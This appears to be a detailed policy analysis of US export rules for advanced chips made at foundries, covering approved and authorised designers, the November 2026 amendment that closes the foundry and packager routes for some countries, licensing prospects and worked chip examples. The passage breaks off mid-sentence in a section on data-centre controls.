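An approved designer is one that the US government has vetted and put on a published list. The first list has 33 names, most of them American. It includes well-known chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but also Boeing, Tesla and the payments company Block, which designs bitcoin-mining chips. The foreign companies on it include MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, Sony and Mitsubishi of Japan, and Infineon, NXP and Nokia of Europe.

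The list of approved packaging companies has 24 names. The best-known specialists are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States. The list also includes TSMC, Samsung and Intel, as well as the foundries GlobalFoundries and UMC. BIS compiled it by looking for companies that already packaged advanced logic chips and had their headquarters outside Macau and the D:5 countries, then vetting each one with other US agencies.

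No mainland Chinese company is on either list, including JCET and Tongfu, two of the world's larger packaging companies. BIS does not consider applicants with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, because it thinks they could come under "significant pressure" to give foundries false information. This concern is more about the applicant's government than the applicant, so a record of good behaviour does not make an applicant eligible.

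For other companies, the End-User Review Committee, which includes several agencies, decides whether to list them. It considers the company's record on export controls, its ability to prevent diversion, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and how well its home country controls exports. It can also suspend or revoke a listing. For the initial lists, the agencies looked at whether a company had a long history of buying advanced chips, which a recently founded shell company would struggle to fake.

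### Authorised designers

Vetting every respectable chip designer in the world before the rule took effect would have been impossible, so BIS created a second, more provisional status. A designer counts as authorised if

- it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which are groups of US partners,
- it is not located in Macau or a D:5 country and has no ultimate parent with headquarters there, and
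- it has agreed to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry must pass on to BIS.

No official examines an authorised designer in advance. BIS relied on designers' location, arguing that these places share the US interest in preventing diversion and that their companies are less likely to lie to a foundry. It noted that companies there account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most orders could go ahead without a licence. Singapore and Israel have chip designers but belong to neither group, so a company there had to become approved or use the foundry or packager route.

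The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended to rely on geography only briefly. Originally, a designer would stay authorised after 13 April 2026 only if it had applied for approved status, and then only for 180 days from its application. A week before the deadline, BIS moved the date to 31 December 2026 in its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). It wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to bring 75 more applications, which are submitted as requests for advisory opinions, and 20 more approved designers.

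Read literally, the arrangement penalises designers that apply early. A designer that applies on the last day of 2026 remains authorised until late June 2027. One that applied on 1 June 2026 would have used up its 180 days by the end of November, before the new date, and would lose its authorised status if BIS had not decided on its application by the end of the year.

### Vetting forms and quarterly reports

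Authorised status brings paperwork, most of it for the foundry. For each authorised designer, the foundry has to complete a form with 21 yes-or-no questions, all phrased so that "yes" is the worrying answer. Some are about whether the company is real:

- Does it lack a website, or use an email address without the company's name in it?
- Is its street address invalid, or the same as that of a military facility?
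- Do public records contradict its account of itself, for instance by showing a handful of employees at a supposedly large enterprise?

The foundry must also check the company's name, address, senior managers and leading engineers against US lists of restricted parties. It must find out whether any parent, subsidiary or ultimate owner has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The remaining questions are about the order: whether the quantity is too large for the company, whether the final destination is a freight forwarder, whether the customer is paying more than the market price, and whether money is coming from a country with no other connection to the deal. A "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a red flag, which it must investigate further before going ahead.

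These questions are sensible, and a careless front company would fail several of them, but one with a few months' preparation and a decent website could pass most. The question about the corporate hierarchy is the most important for detecting a Chinese buyer behind a front company in, say, Japan, but it depends on records that a determined buyer would try to falsify.

Every three months the foundry sends BIS the completed forms and a list of the products it sold to each authorised designer that fall under 3A090.a or under the presumption, with the number of each. The first report was due on 31 May 2025. Foundries do not have to report on approved designers. BIS put the duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, while they have many customers. The reports also let BIS compare what a designer orders from different foundries, which no single foundry can do.

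BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 375 more licence applications a year. It also expected 1,704 additional submissions of other kinds, including these reports, and estimated that the extra work would take 385 hours. That is less than 14 minutes per submission, which seems very little for a form that requires checking a company's owners and its engineers' career histories.

It is unclear whether BIS has pressed foundries to do all this. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House of Representatives called on the government to enforce a Biden-era export control so that chipmakers "conduct adequate due diligence on their customers".

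### What the chip industry objected to

In comments sent to BIS on 14 March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepted that export controls are necessary and did not ask BIS to withdraw the rule. Three of its seven requests concerned chips that were unlikely to be used for AI but that foundries still had to treat as possible AI chips.

The association's broadest request was to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors from the presumption. It suggested that if BIS was worried about small chips with HBM, it could limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent fast connection between dies. The association argued that such chips were unlikely to be useful for training AI models.

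That is probably true of them individually. The H200, scaled down to 9 billion transistors in the same crude way as before, would have a TPP of about 1,780, a ninth of the original, and training a large model would take very many of them. But the chip would keep its performance density of 19.4, and with a TPP above 1,600 it would still fall under 3A090.a if its designer meant it for data centres. An exemption at 10 billion transistors would therefore have let through some chips that BIS's own limits cover. With the condition about HBM and fast connections, though, the loss would have been small, and many ordinary chips would have been exempt from the paperwork.

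The association had a better case on multi-project wafers. A set of masks for an advanced chip is expensive, so foundries let several customers share one wafer to test their designs. Each customer gets a few hundred dies, usually unpackaged. The foundry route isn't available for dies the foundry hasn't packaged, and a small company with a prototype may have no approved packager either. The association asked BIS to exempt these wafers or to accept the foundry's attestation about the bare die. Failing that, it proposed a ceiling of 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer on each production run. Heim's estimate for the Sophgo design is about 3 million dies, or 5,000 times the proposed die limit, so an allowance that small would have been of little use to Huawei.

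A related request concerned test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process. The foundry may send them to an outside company for packaging and then get them back. The presumption applied to these chips too, even though there is no customer who could be lying.

Another objection was that the packager route required an attestation too early. A foundry needs the packaging company's attestation before it ships the wafers, when the finished package does not yet exist. The packaging company can only attest to a plan, and even for that it needs technical details from the foundry. BIS had justified the foundry route by saying that a foundry that does its own packaging will "know definitively" what is in the final product, but a packaging company does not yet have that knowledge when it attests. The association proposed dropping the attestation when a foundry ships to an approved packaging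 company. BIS would have given up little, because the packaging company faces the same presumption when it ships the finished chip.

The association also asked BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors, which have no electrical function but keep the chip's surface even during manufacturing. Dummies don't affect the estimate from density and area. They could affect the exact count, in which BIS wants both "active and passive" transistors, so the designer of a borderline chip would want to know whether to include them.

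The association also made two comments about the list of approved packaging companies. BIS had not said whether approval of a company also covers its subsidiaries, and the association wanted it to cover them all. If BIS refused, the association wanted a parent company's attestation to be enough for a plant in a D:5 country, such as Amkor's in Shanghai. BIS had good reason to hesitate, since the foundry route expressly excludes packaging in China.

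The other comment was that BIS had made companies that only test chips eligible for the list. In the association's view, only the company that assembles the package can verify the number of transistors. Ardentec, a Taiwanese company on the list, is mainly a testing business.

The association asked BIS to publish answers to its technical questions quickly, but BIS does not appear to have done so. BIS's April 2026 amendment changed only one date in the text of the presumption, so more than a year after the comments, the rule still had no exemption for prototypes or test chips and no transistor limit for 2028.

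## What did the November 2026 rule change for foundries and packaging companies?

Since 31 January 2025, foundries have had to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a 3A090.a data-centre chip. The November 2026 rule kept this presumption but removed, for some designers, two of the three ways to overcome it.

Some press coverage blurred what the rule changed. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, described the rules as flagging "decade-old 16nm and 14nm nodes" and said they meant that chip factories can no longer judge a design's performance from the customer's specifications. The restriction on relying on those specifications isn't new either. It came with the January 2025 foundry rule, and a data sheet is still enough for approved and authorised designers.

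### Who lost the foundry and packager routes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that its amendments reduce "the number of pathways to overcome the presumptions" for designers in places where advanced AI chips need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the change applies to designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

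이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported in South Korea's *Electronic Times* that the foundry and packager routes no longer work if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country of concern (Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5) or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Macau, which the chip rules treat like a D:5 country, is also covered. Affected designers can use only the designer route, which requires approved or authorised status.

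| Chip designer | Routes under the January 2025 rule | Routes since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | All three | All three |
| Authorised | All three | All three, but the status ends after 31 December 2026 unless the designer has applied for approval |
| Neither, and no link to a listed place | Foundry, packager | Foundry, packager |
| Neither, and located or with its ultimate parent in one of the five added countries, or in a D:1 or D:4 country that is not also in D:5 | Foundry, packager | None, unless it becomes approved |
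| Neither, and with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China | Foundry, packager | None, and BIS does not consider it for approval |

The group in the middle row will probably grow in 2027. A Japanese or Taiwanese designer that lets its authorised status lapse can still have its chips released based on a transistor count if it has no parent in a listed place. In January 2027, the limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion transistors, but this will now help only designers that still have these two routes.

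The restriction may not apply to a few US partners on the list. Israel, for example, is in Country Group D:4, but it is also in A:6, one of the partner groups that BIS left out of the licence requirement for advanced chips in October 2023. BIS describes the affected designers as those in destinations that "face a license requirement", so Israeli designers would still have both routes. The list in the *Electronic Times* makes no exception for such countries. BIS's description is probably the better guide, because it would make little sense to distrust designers in a country if anyone can send the finished AI chip there without a licence.

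The same description suggests that the list could grow, because the Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries for the licence requirement that now applies to Singapore and the other four. If the routes depend on that requirement, designating a country would also close them to every unapproved designer there.

It is also unclear what "located" means for a company with offices in several countries. The January 2025 foundry rule used "located" and "headquartered" as separate conditions in its test for authorised designers, so they presumably mean different things. A company run from Tokyo with most of its engineers in Shanghai might be located in China for this purpose. The question is harder when a second company does part of the design work, because the January 2025 rule defined the foundry and the packaging company but not the designer.

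The rule change affects packaging companies as well as foundries. 이 counts six South Korean companies on the approved list: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. They are still approved, but their attestations no longer help a designer in a listed place. According to the same article, the exemption had mainly been used by smaller designers without approved status.

The presumption applies whenever a packaging company wants to ship a chip, so it also covers dies the company received before the rule changed. Suppose TSMC sent wafers for a Chinese designer to an approved packaging company in October 2026, after receiving that company's attestation. If the packaging company finished the chips in December, it would have to presume they were 3A090.a chips, even though TSMC had sent it the same silicon without a licence.

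### How a foundry decides now

A foundry with an order from a designer now has to go through these steps:

1. Check the process. If the chip is not a logic chip, or if it uses planar transistors on a node older than 16/14 nm, there is no presumption and the foundry classifies it in the ordinary way.
2. Check the designer's status. An approved or authorised designer can provide a data sheet with the chip's TPP and performance density. Figures outside 3A090.a overcome the presumption. If the figures are inside, the chip really is a 3A090.a chip, and the foundry goes to step 5.
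3. Check where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a designer without either status has a link to a listed place, the presumption stands and the foundry goes to step 5.
4. Check the packaging and the transistor count. For any other designer, the foundry's attestation or an approved packaging company's can overcome the presumption. Without one, the foundry goes to step 5.
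5. Treat the chip as a 3A090.a data-centre chip and work out whether the shipment needs a licence.

A chip that passes at step 2 or step 4 can still need a licence, for example if it meets the lower limits of 3A090.b or if the customer is on the Entity List.

Step 3, which depends on who owns the customer, is new. A foundry can't measure ownership as it can the node and the transistor count, which the Bureau of Industry and Security called "verifiable technical metrics" in January 2025. It has to rely on company registers, the customer's own statements and any other evidence it can find. Foundries already had to ask about ownership on the vetting form for authorised designers. For other customers without approved status, ownership now determines whether the transistor count matters.

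Step 5 has also changed, because BIS has rescinded the worldwide licence requirement that still applied, on paper, to presumed 3A090.a chips. The foundry now has to look at two things:

- Where the chip is going. It needs a licence for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries (apart from the excluded partners), for Macau and for the five added countries.
- Whom the chip is for. It needs a licence anywhere in the world if it is for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

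If the answer to either question above is yes, the foundry will normally have to apply for a licence, because the usual exceptions are little help. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception covers 3A090.a chips only if they come from approved or authorised designers. The exceptions for powerful gaming chips do not cover data-centre chips, and the foundry must presume that this is a data-centre chip.

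### What the "loophole" was

The Straits Times reported that the new rules close a "manufacturing loophole". To use it, Chinese investors would set up a front company in South-East Asia, divide the computing power they want among chips that each stay below the transistor limit, and order the chips from a foundry in South Korea or Taiwan.

Until November 2026, a company in Shanghai could use the foundry and packager routes under its own name, so a front company was useful but not essential. Front companies mattered more for getting around other rules, such as the Entity List and the headquarters test, which depend on who the customer is.

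Part of what these routes allowed was perfectly legal. On a 7 nm process with a density of 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a package reaches the limit of 30 billion at a die area of

$$\frac{30{,}000}{90} \approx 333 \text{ mm}^2.$$

A data-centre chip of that size is outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b if its TPP is below 1,600. At 1,600, its performance density reaches 4.8, which puts it in 3A090.b. A Chinese designer could therefore truthfully describe a chip with a TPP of 1,590, have TSMC make and package it, and receive it without needing a licence under either entry. The package could contain HBM, since the 30 billion limit applied with or without it. About ten such chips have the raw computing power of one Nvidia H200, though connecting them takes money and power, and together they would not work as well as one large chip.

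The illegal version was more powerful. A designer could understate the TPP of a chip like the scaled-down H200 described earlier, which has 29 billion transistors and an actual TPP of roughly 5,740, and the foundry could not detect the lie from its transistor count. Three such chips would match an H200.

A customer could also lie about the chip's purpose. Once the transistor count had overcome the presumption, the foundry had to decide how much to trust the customer's promise that a chip with a TPP below 4,800 was only for cars.

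For designers in the listed places, BIS has dealt with all of this by no longer accepting the transistor count as evidence. That is a blunt solution, but by the same scaling, BIS would have had to lower the limit to about 8 billion transistors to bring the TPP below 1,600, and many phone processors have more than that.

The November 2026 rule's list of countries also makes some front companies easier to stop. A front company in Malaysia without approved status now fails at step 3 because of its address, even if the foundry doesn't know who is behind it. A front company in Japan fails only if somebody discovers its Chinese parent. Otherwise it can still use the foundry and packager routes, or claim authorised status and send the foundry a false data sheet.

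It is harder to establish how often Chinese designers used these routes to obtain AI chips. In its summary of the rule, BIS refers to companies that "seek to leverage" foundries in third countries, but it gives no number of orders or chips.

### Did BIS scrap an exemption for non-AI chips?

*TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules also scrap an exemption that let chipmakers argue a chip was outside the controls because it was for a non-AI use, such as a smartphone. This is close to right about the effect but wrong about the mechanism.

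None of the three routes depended on whether a chip was for AI. In 2025, a foundry could not release a chip just by showing that it was for phones, because the foundry had to presume that the chip was designed or marketed for data centres.

The exclusion that depends on a chip's purpose is Note 2 to 3A090, which covers less powerful chips that are not for data centres. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule does not list the removal of Note 2 among the changes. But the foundry could use Note 2 only after overcoming the presumption. Before November, it could do that for a Chinese phone company's chip on the transistor count, and Note 2 could then take the chip out of 3A090 if it was powerful enough for its purpose to matter. Now that the foundry and packager routes are closed, the foundry can no longer use Note 2.

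Most phone chips were outside 3A090 on performance alone, even without Note 2, because their TPP is far below 1,600. But their designers have lost a way to prove this that the foundry can accept.

A distributor that exports the same phone chip can still classify it by its real performance and purpose. BIS therefore does not treat every phone chip as an AI chip, although a foundry working for a Chinese designer more or less has to.

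### Four chips under the new rule

Take a phone processor that a company in Shenzhen has designed for TSMC's 5 nm process. It has 15 billion transistors by BIS's formula. Its processing units together manage 60 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so

$$\text{TPP} = 60 \times 8 = 480.$$

These figures are invented but reasonable for a good phone. The chip's TPP is less than a third of 1,600, so it is well below the 3A090.a threshold. Until November 2026, TSMC could package it, attest that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors and deliver it without a licence under that entry. Now the chip is presumed to fall under 3A090.a, so TSMC needs a licence to deliver it. Even an accurate data sheet from the designer doesn't remove that requirement, because a Chinese company can't be an approved or authorised designer.

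A Chinese phone maker can avoid the problem by buying a processor from Qualcomm or MediaTek. The US government has vetted both companies as approved designers, so a data sheet from either overcomes the presumption. TSMC could make a faster phone chip for Qualcomm on the same production line, and Qualcomm could sell it to a phone maker in Shenzhen without a 3A090.a licence.

The transistor limit was even less of an obstacle for a 16 nm chip from a Chinese designer, such as one for a car or a network switch. The largest die that a standard lithography machine can print has only about 25.7 billion transistors at that node, so a single die could not have reached 30 billion, except in unusual cases such as wafer-sized processors.

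Such a chip is also very unlikely to be a 3A090.a chip. To qualify, it would need a TPP of 4,800 on the largest possible die, or about 5.6 per square millimetre, and a performance density of 5.92 on most smaller dies. Nvidia's V100, its leading AI chip of 2017, used TSMC's 12 nm process, an improved version of 16 nm. It could perform 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers with a die of 815 square millimetres, which gives a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5. Today that is too low even for 3A090.b. A more specialised design might do better, as the simulated 12 nm chip Galileo suggests, but an ordinary car chip is far below the 3A090.a thresholds.

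Even so, TSMC must now treat the 16 nm car chip like the phone processor. It has to presume that the car chip is a data-centre chip, and it needs a licence to deliver it to the Chinese designer. The presumption is wrong more often for chips like this one than for any others the new rule affects. BIS could have kept the foundry route for single-die packages at 16/14 nm with little risk, because the size of the die already limits what the chip can do.

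The result for a locally owned start-up in Singapore depends more on where its chips go. A Singapore company cannot be an authorised designer, so the start-up had to rely on the foundry and packager routes, neither of which it can now use. Unlike the Shenzhen company, it can apply to become an approved designer. Until BIS approves it, TSMC has to treat its chips as 3A090.a chips and needs a licence to send them to Singapore.

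However, TSMC may not need a licence to send the start-up's chips to a packaging company in Taiwan. Taiwan is not on the list of licence destinations, the start-up has no Chinese parent, and BIS has rescinded the worldwide requirement. If the packaging company then sends the finished chips straight to a customer in Japan, that shipment should not need a licence either. This follows from BIS's account of the rescission, but a cautious foundry might want to ask BIS first. A start-up that sells mainly to Japan or Europe could therefore be much better off than one that sells in Singapore.

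If the start-up belonged to an American company in California, the presumption would still stand, but TSMC could also deliver the chips to Singapore without a licence, provided that BIS received the required reports.

The last example is a chip designer in Taipei that belongs to a Shanghai group. Its Taiwan headquarters meets one of the conditions for authorised status, but its ultimate parent disqualifies it. Before November it could use the foundry and packager routes, and it still could if BIS had based the change only on a designer's location. According to both Morrison Foerster and the *Electronic Times*, the headquarters test closes those routes to it.

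This chip would need a licence even if TSMC delivered it from a factory in Hsinchu to an office in Taipei and it never left Taiwan. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about whether the 2023 licence requirement still covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups. BIS guidance issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed that it did, wherever the subsidiary operates. The guidance applied to chips already in the advanced computing entries. The November 2026 rule extends the practical effect to phone and car chips as well, because it leaves the presumption in place for designers like this one.

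If the designer in Taipei were independent and a Shanghai fund owned 20% of it, the fund would not normally be its ultimate parent, so the designer could still be authorised. For the new controls on data centres, BIS expects foundries to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. A foundry that finds such a stake will probably want to know more about it, even if the stake does not rule out any of the routes.

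### Dates and legal status

BIS filed the rule for public inspection on Monday, 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication that Thursday. Foundries therefore had three days to find out which of their customers were affected. The January 2025 foundry rule had given companies 15 days after it took effect to comply.

US export-control law allows BIS to put an interim final rule like this one into force without first publishing a proposal, and BIS can still amend it in response to comments. Morrison Foerster gives the comment deadline as 19 January 2027. Sixty days from publication is 18 January, but that is a federal holiday.

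The same firm says the rule gives 30 days of relief to goods already in transit, if they meet certain conditions. If the 30 days run from the day the rule took effect, they end on 19 December 2026. The equivalent clause in the January 2025 rule covered only goods already aboard a carrier under an actual order. If BIS has used similar conditions this time, the clause does not cover chips still in production. An advanced wafer usually spends two or three months in the factory, so a Chinese designer could have ordered and paid for chips in September that TSMC could not deliver in December without a licence.

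The January 2025 foundry rule was also an interim final rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not replaced it with a final version before amending the presumption in November 2026. BIS's deadline for authorised designers is 31 December 2026, almost three weeks before the comment period on the new rule ends. Designers in Taiwan, Japan and Europe that are not yet approved will have to apply by that deadline to keep using the designer route, whatever BIS later decides about the comments.

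## Can an affected designer still get its chips made?

Foundries may still work for Chinese designers under the November 2026 rule. If a designer can no longer use the foundry and packager routes, its foundry can apply for an export licence. The designer can also redesign the chip for an older planar process or take the order to a foundry in China. If it has no parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, it can also apply for approved status.

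### Applying for a licence

A foundry needs the licence only to ship a chip, so the company that ships it normally applies. This is the foundry, or the packaging company if it has the finished chips. US regulations also let a foreign buyer apply for a licence to reexport. The applicant uses BIS's online system to describe the chip, state its quantity, value and purpose, and name everyone who will handle or use it. A licence usually lasts four years, which could cover most of a phone chip's time in production.

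Samsung and TSMC have told Chinese customers that they will withhold certain processors while licence applications are pending, according to *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's *Segye Ilbo*.

An application allows BIS to consider a Chinese designer's own evidence. TSMC can't rely on a data sheet from a company in Shenzhen, even if it's accurate, but BIS can read it, ask for more detail and compare it with what other US agencies know about the company.

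The difficulty is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews license applications for advanced chips going to China or to Chinese-owned companies with a presumption of denial. BIS kept that policy in its January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200, with an exception for the H200 and similar chips. The policy covers a delivery from Taiwan to Shenzhen as well as one from TSMC to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Taipei.

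The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote this policy for actual AI chips, but it applies equally to a car chip that counts as a 3A090.a chip only because no one BIS trusts has vouched for it. This mattered less when a foundry could release such a chip based on its transistor count. In its summary of the November 2026 rule, BIS promises case-by-case review under the new control on data centres but does not mention a new review policy for foundries' chips.

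BIS presumes it will deny an application, but it can approve one if the applicant makes a good enough case. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) cites an industry source who told the Financial Times that the US government would probably license consumer phone chips. That is plausible, because BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of these companies, which sounds more like it wants to see the orders than to stop them all. But this is one unnamed person's expectation, and for it to come true, BIS would have to routinely make exceptions to its written policy.

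The same source warned that licensing delays could disrupt production considerably. US rules give the agencies 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but that period can pause, for instance while the applicant answers questions. By early December 2026, just over two weeks after the new rule took effect, no licence decision under it seems to have become public.

A foundry can save time by applying for a license when production starts, since making the wafers takes about as much time as the agencies have to decide. If BIS refuses, someone has to pay for the wafers, and a foundry would presumably want the customer to do so. Applying early doesn't help with chips that were already finished in November.

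A few older products may not need a licence. BIS had imposed certain licence requirements by individual notice, then exempted some chips from them. The law firm WSGR notes that the January 2025 foundry rule also exempted chips from its own licence requirements if BIS had granted them such an exemption in the previous 12 months, unless BIS took further action. The November 2026 rule might count as further action, so a foundry would be wise to ask whether it does.

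Designers in Singapore and the other added countries have better prospects. If BIS extends the presumption of approval from its October 2023 policy to these countries, a locally owned start-up should usually get its licence.

The *Segye Ilbo* article describes a licence requirement for exports to any country, which would include the start-up's chips for Japan. But BIS says it has rescinded the worldwide requirement.

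### Does the exception for the H200 help?

Under the January 2026 rule, a chip for China or Macau gets case-by-case review instead of presumed denial only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

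Ordinary chips from Chinese designers pass both tests easily. The trouble is with the other conditions, which suit an American company exporting a product that it already sells at home. The table compares the H200 with a phone processor that a Shenzhen company has designed and TSMC has made:

| Condition | Nvidia H200 | Shenzhen phone processor |
|---|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 | Yes: 15,832 | Yes: 480 |
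| Memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Yes: 4,800 | Yes: about 70 |
| Export to China from the United States | Yes, if Nvidia brings the chips there first | Only with a detour |
| Shipments to China at most half of shipments to US customers | Yes, up to that limit | No, unless it sells in the United States |
| No delay to US orders and no diversion of foundry capacity from US users | Exporter must certify this | Exporter must certify this |
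| Independent test in the United States | Yes | Only with a detour |

The Bureau of Industry and Security still presumes it will deny a license to send the same chips to China from anywhere except the United States. TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the product to the United States before it can use the exception. A Chinese designer could in principle do the same, because sending a chip from Taiwan to the United States is not a reexport. A US laboratory with no financial interest in the deal could then test a sample from each batch, and an exporter could apply to send the rest to China.

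The sales condition is much harder to meet. BIS compares the total computing power of the chips going to China with that of the same chips shipped to customers in the United States for use there. For a single model this comes down to the number of units:

$$\text{units to China} \le 0.5 \times \text{units to US customers}.$$

If Nvidia had delivered 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China. The same formula would allow no shipments to China of a phone processor that has no American customers.

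In its summary of the rule, BIS also limits the exception to chips that were commercially available in the United States on 15 January 2026. The certifications in the regulation do not include this condition, but if BIS enforces it, no newer design can qualify.

A Chinese designer with many American customers would have a chance of getting its chips made. Bitmain of Beijing may be the most likely example, since it sells many bitcoin-mining machines to American companies. The exporter would still have to certify that making chips for China would not take foundry capacity from US users of chips at a similar or more advanced node. That would be hard to promise for a busy 5 nm line that also serves big American customers.

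Some of the remaining conditions are reasonable for a data centre full of H200s but make little sense for a phone or a car. The exporter has to describe the recipient's physical security, list certain remote users, and explain how the recipient will prevent remote access by military users.

Under the rules as written, a Chinese company has a better chance of importing an H200 than of getting its own phone processor from TSMC, even though the H200 has 33 times the TPP. BIS expected the exception to bring 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they can expect case-by-case review. By the same reasoning, some foundries may not apply for licenses for Chinese designers' chips while BIS presumes denial.

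### Becoming an approved designer

A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China cannot be approved or authorised. Approval can help designers in the five added countries, and in D:1 or D:4 countries that are not also in D:5, such as Saudi Arabia.

Under the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers applications from companies that have designed chips or have credible plans to do so, so start-ups may qualify. The applicant emails a request for an advisory opinion with details of its identity, ownership and record-keeping, and agrees to follow the rules for listed companies.

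The End-User Review Committee has members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and other agencies where appropriate. It handles these requests under a procedure from an older programme for vetted foreign buyers. Adding a company takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a designer off the list. The committee also considers whether it needs to inspect the company on site first.

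Applying carries little legal risk, because a refusal does not create a new licence requirement and the company can still receive licences or be approved later. An approved company must promptly report any material change, presumably including a change of owner.

BIS's explanation of the rule describes applicants as designers "with plans to produce one or more ICs classified under ECCN 3A090.a", which could discourage some small companies from applying. A company that makes only car chips may not think it has such plans, even though its chips are presumed to fall under 3A090.a. BIS probably didn't mean to exclude such a company, since the eligibility conditions don't mention AI chips.

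Approval times are hard to estimate. When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the date for authorised designers to 31 December 2026, it expected only about one more approved designer for every four extra requests. It did not explain why approvals would rise by less than requests.

Authorised status covers up to 180 days of the wait, but a designer based in Singapore or Malaysia has to wait without it. Malaysia's SkyeChip nonetheless expects no material impact, according to Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions*.

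The deadline matters most to a designer that is based in a country such as Japan but belongs to a Singapore group. It can't use the foundry or packager routes because of its parent's location. It can still use the designer route, because the conditions for authorised status exclude only parents in Macau or a D:5 country. If its 180 days run out before BIS decides, it loses that route too, whereas a Japanese-owned competitor can still rely on a transistor count.

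It is unclear whether a designer can apply late. BIS wrote in April 2026 that applications "must be received by December 31, 2026". But WSGR, describing the original version with its April date, wrote that a qualifying company that applied after that date would be authorised for 180 days. On that reading, a designer that applied in March 2027 would be authorised again until September.

A Chinese company might also hire an approved designer such as Broadcom, Marvell or MediaTek, all of which design custom chips for other companies. If one of them designed a phone chip for a Shenzhen company and supplied the data sheet, a foundry might be able to accept it. But the January 2025 rule does not define "designer", so it is unclear how much of the work the approved company would have to do. An actual AI chip would still need a licence, and the approved company would risk its place on the approved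 list if the data sheet were wrong.

### Going back to planar transistors

A planar 28 nm chip is outside the presumption, so the foundry can classify it by its actual performance even if the designer is Chinese. Customers on the Entity List, such as Huawei and Sophgo, can still need a licence, and TSMC reportedly sets its own limits on some 28 nm orders.

For a modern phone processor, 28 nm is hopeless. Nvidia's M40 fits about 13 million transistors into a square millimetre at that node. At the same density, the Shenzhen processor with 15 billion transistors would need a die of

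$$\frac{15{,}000}{13} \approx 1{,}150 \text{ mm}^2,$$

which is too large for a standard lithography machine to print at once. The designer could split it into two dies, but the pair would use far too much power for a phone.

A 16 nm car chip could be moved to 28 nm, but it would cost more to make. A chip with 2.5 billion transistors on 100 square millimetres, about the density of Nvidia's 16 nm P100, would take up 192 square millimetres at the density of the 28 nm M40. A standard 300 mm wafer would then hold about 320 complete dies instead of 640, and a larger die is more likely to have a defect. A 28 nm wafer costs less, which offsets part of the increase.

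If TSMC's 55% power saving between 28 and 16 nm holds for the car chip, running at the same speed would take

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.55} \approx 2.2$$

times as much power after the move. The designer could instead accept a slower chip: a 35% speed advantage for 16 nm means that the 28 nm version runs at about 74% of the speed. A chip that controls windows or headlights can probably live with either. One that processes several camera images at once may not.

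Some planar processes are better than ordinary 28 nm. GlobalFoundries offers one at 22 nm that builds flat transistors in a very thin layer of silicon on an insulator. The insulator blocks much of the leakage that caused problems for planar transistors at small sizes. Chips made with this process are also outside the presumption.

Whichever process the designer picks, it has to lay out the circuit again with the new process's building blocks, pay for new masks and test the result. A car maker will want to run its own tests as well. This could easily take more than a year, so switching is an option for the next product but not for the chips that TSMC held back in November.

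An AI chip designer would lose the most. Nvidia's M40, a large data-centre chip made at 28 nm, performed about 7 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of roughly 220, about a seventieth of the H200's. Circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices would improve on this considerably, but a 28 nm chip would have about an eighth as many transistors per square millimetre as the H200's processor.

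## Why was the rule issued in November 2026, and what else does it do?

The foundry amendments are one part of a rule that deals mainly with rented computing power. US export controls had made it hard for a Chinese company to buy an Nvidia H200, but not to rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet, with only data crossing the border. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this gap to January 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS repeated this view in 2014.

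### The control on data centres

The November 2026 rule mostly leaves that opinion alone and controls the delivery of the chips instead. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer AI chips, or computers containing them, if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total of 12 million TPP. In H200s, that is

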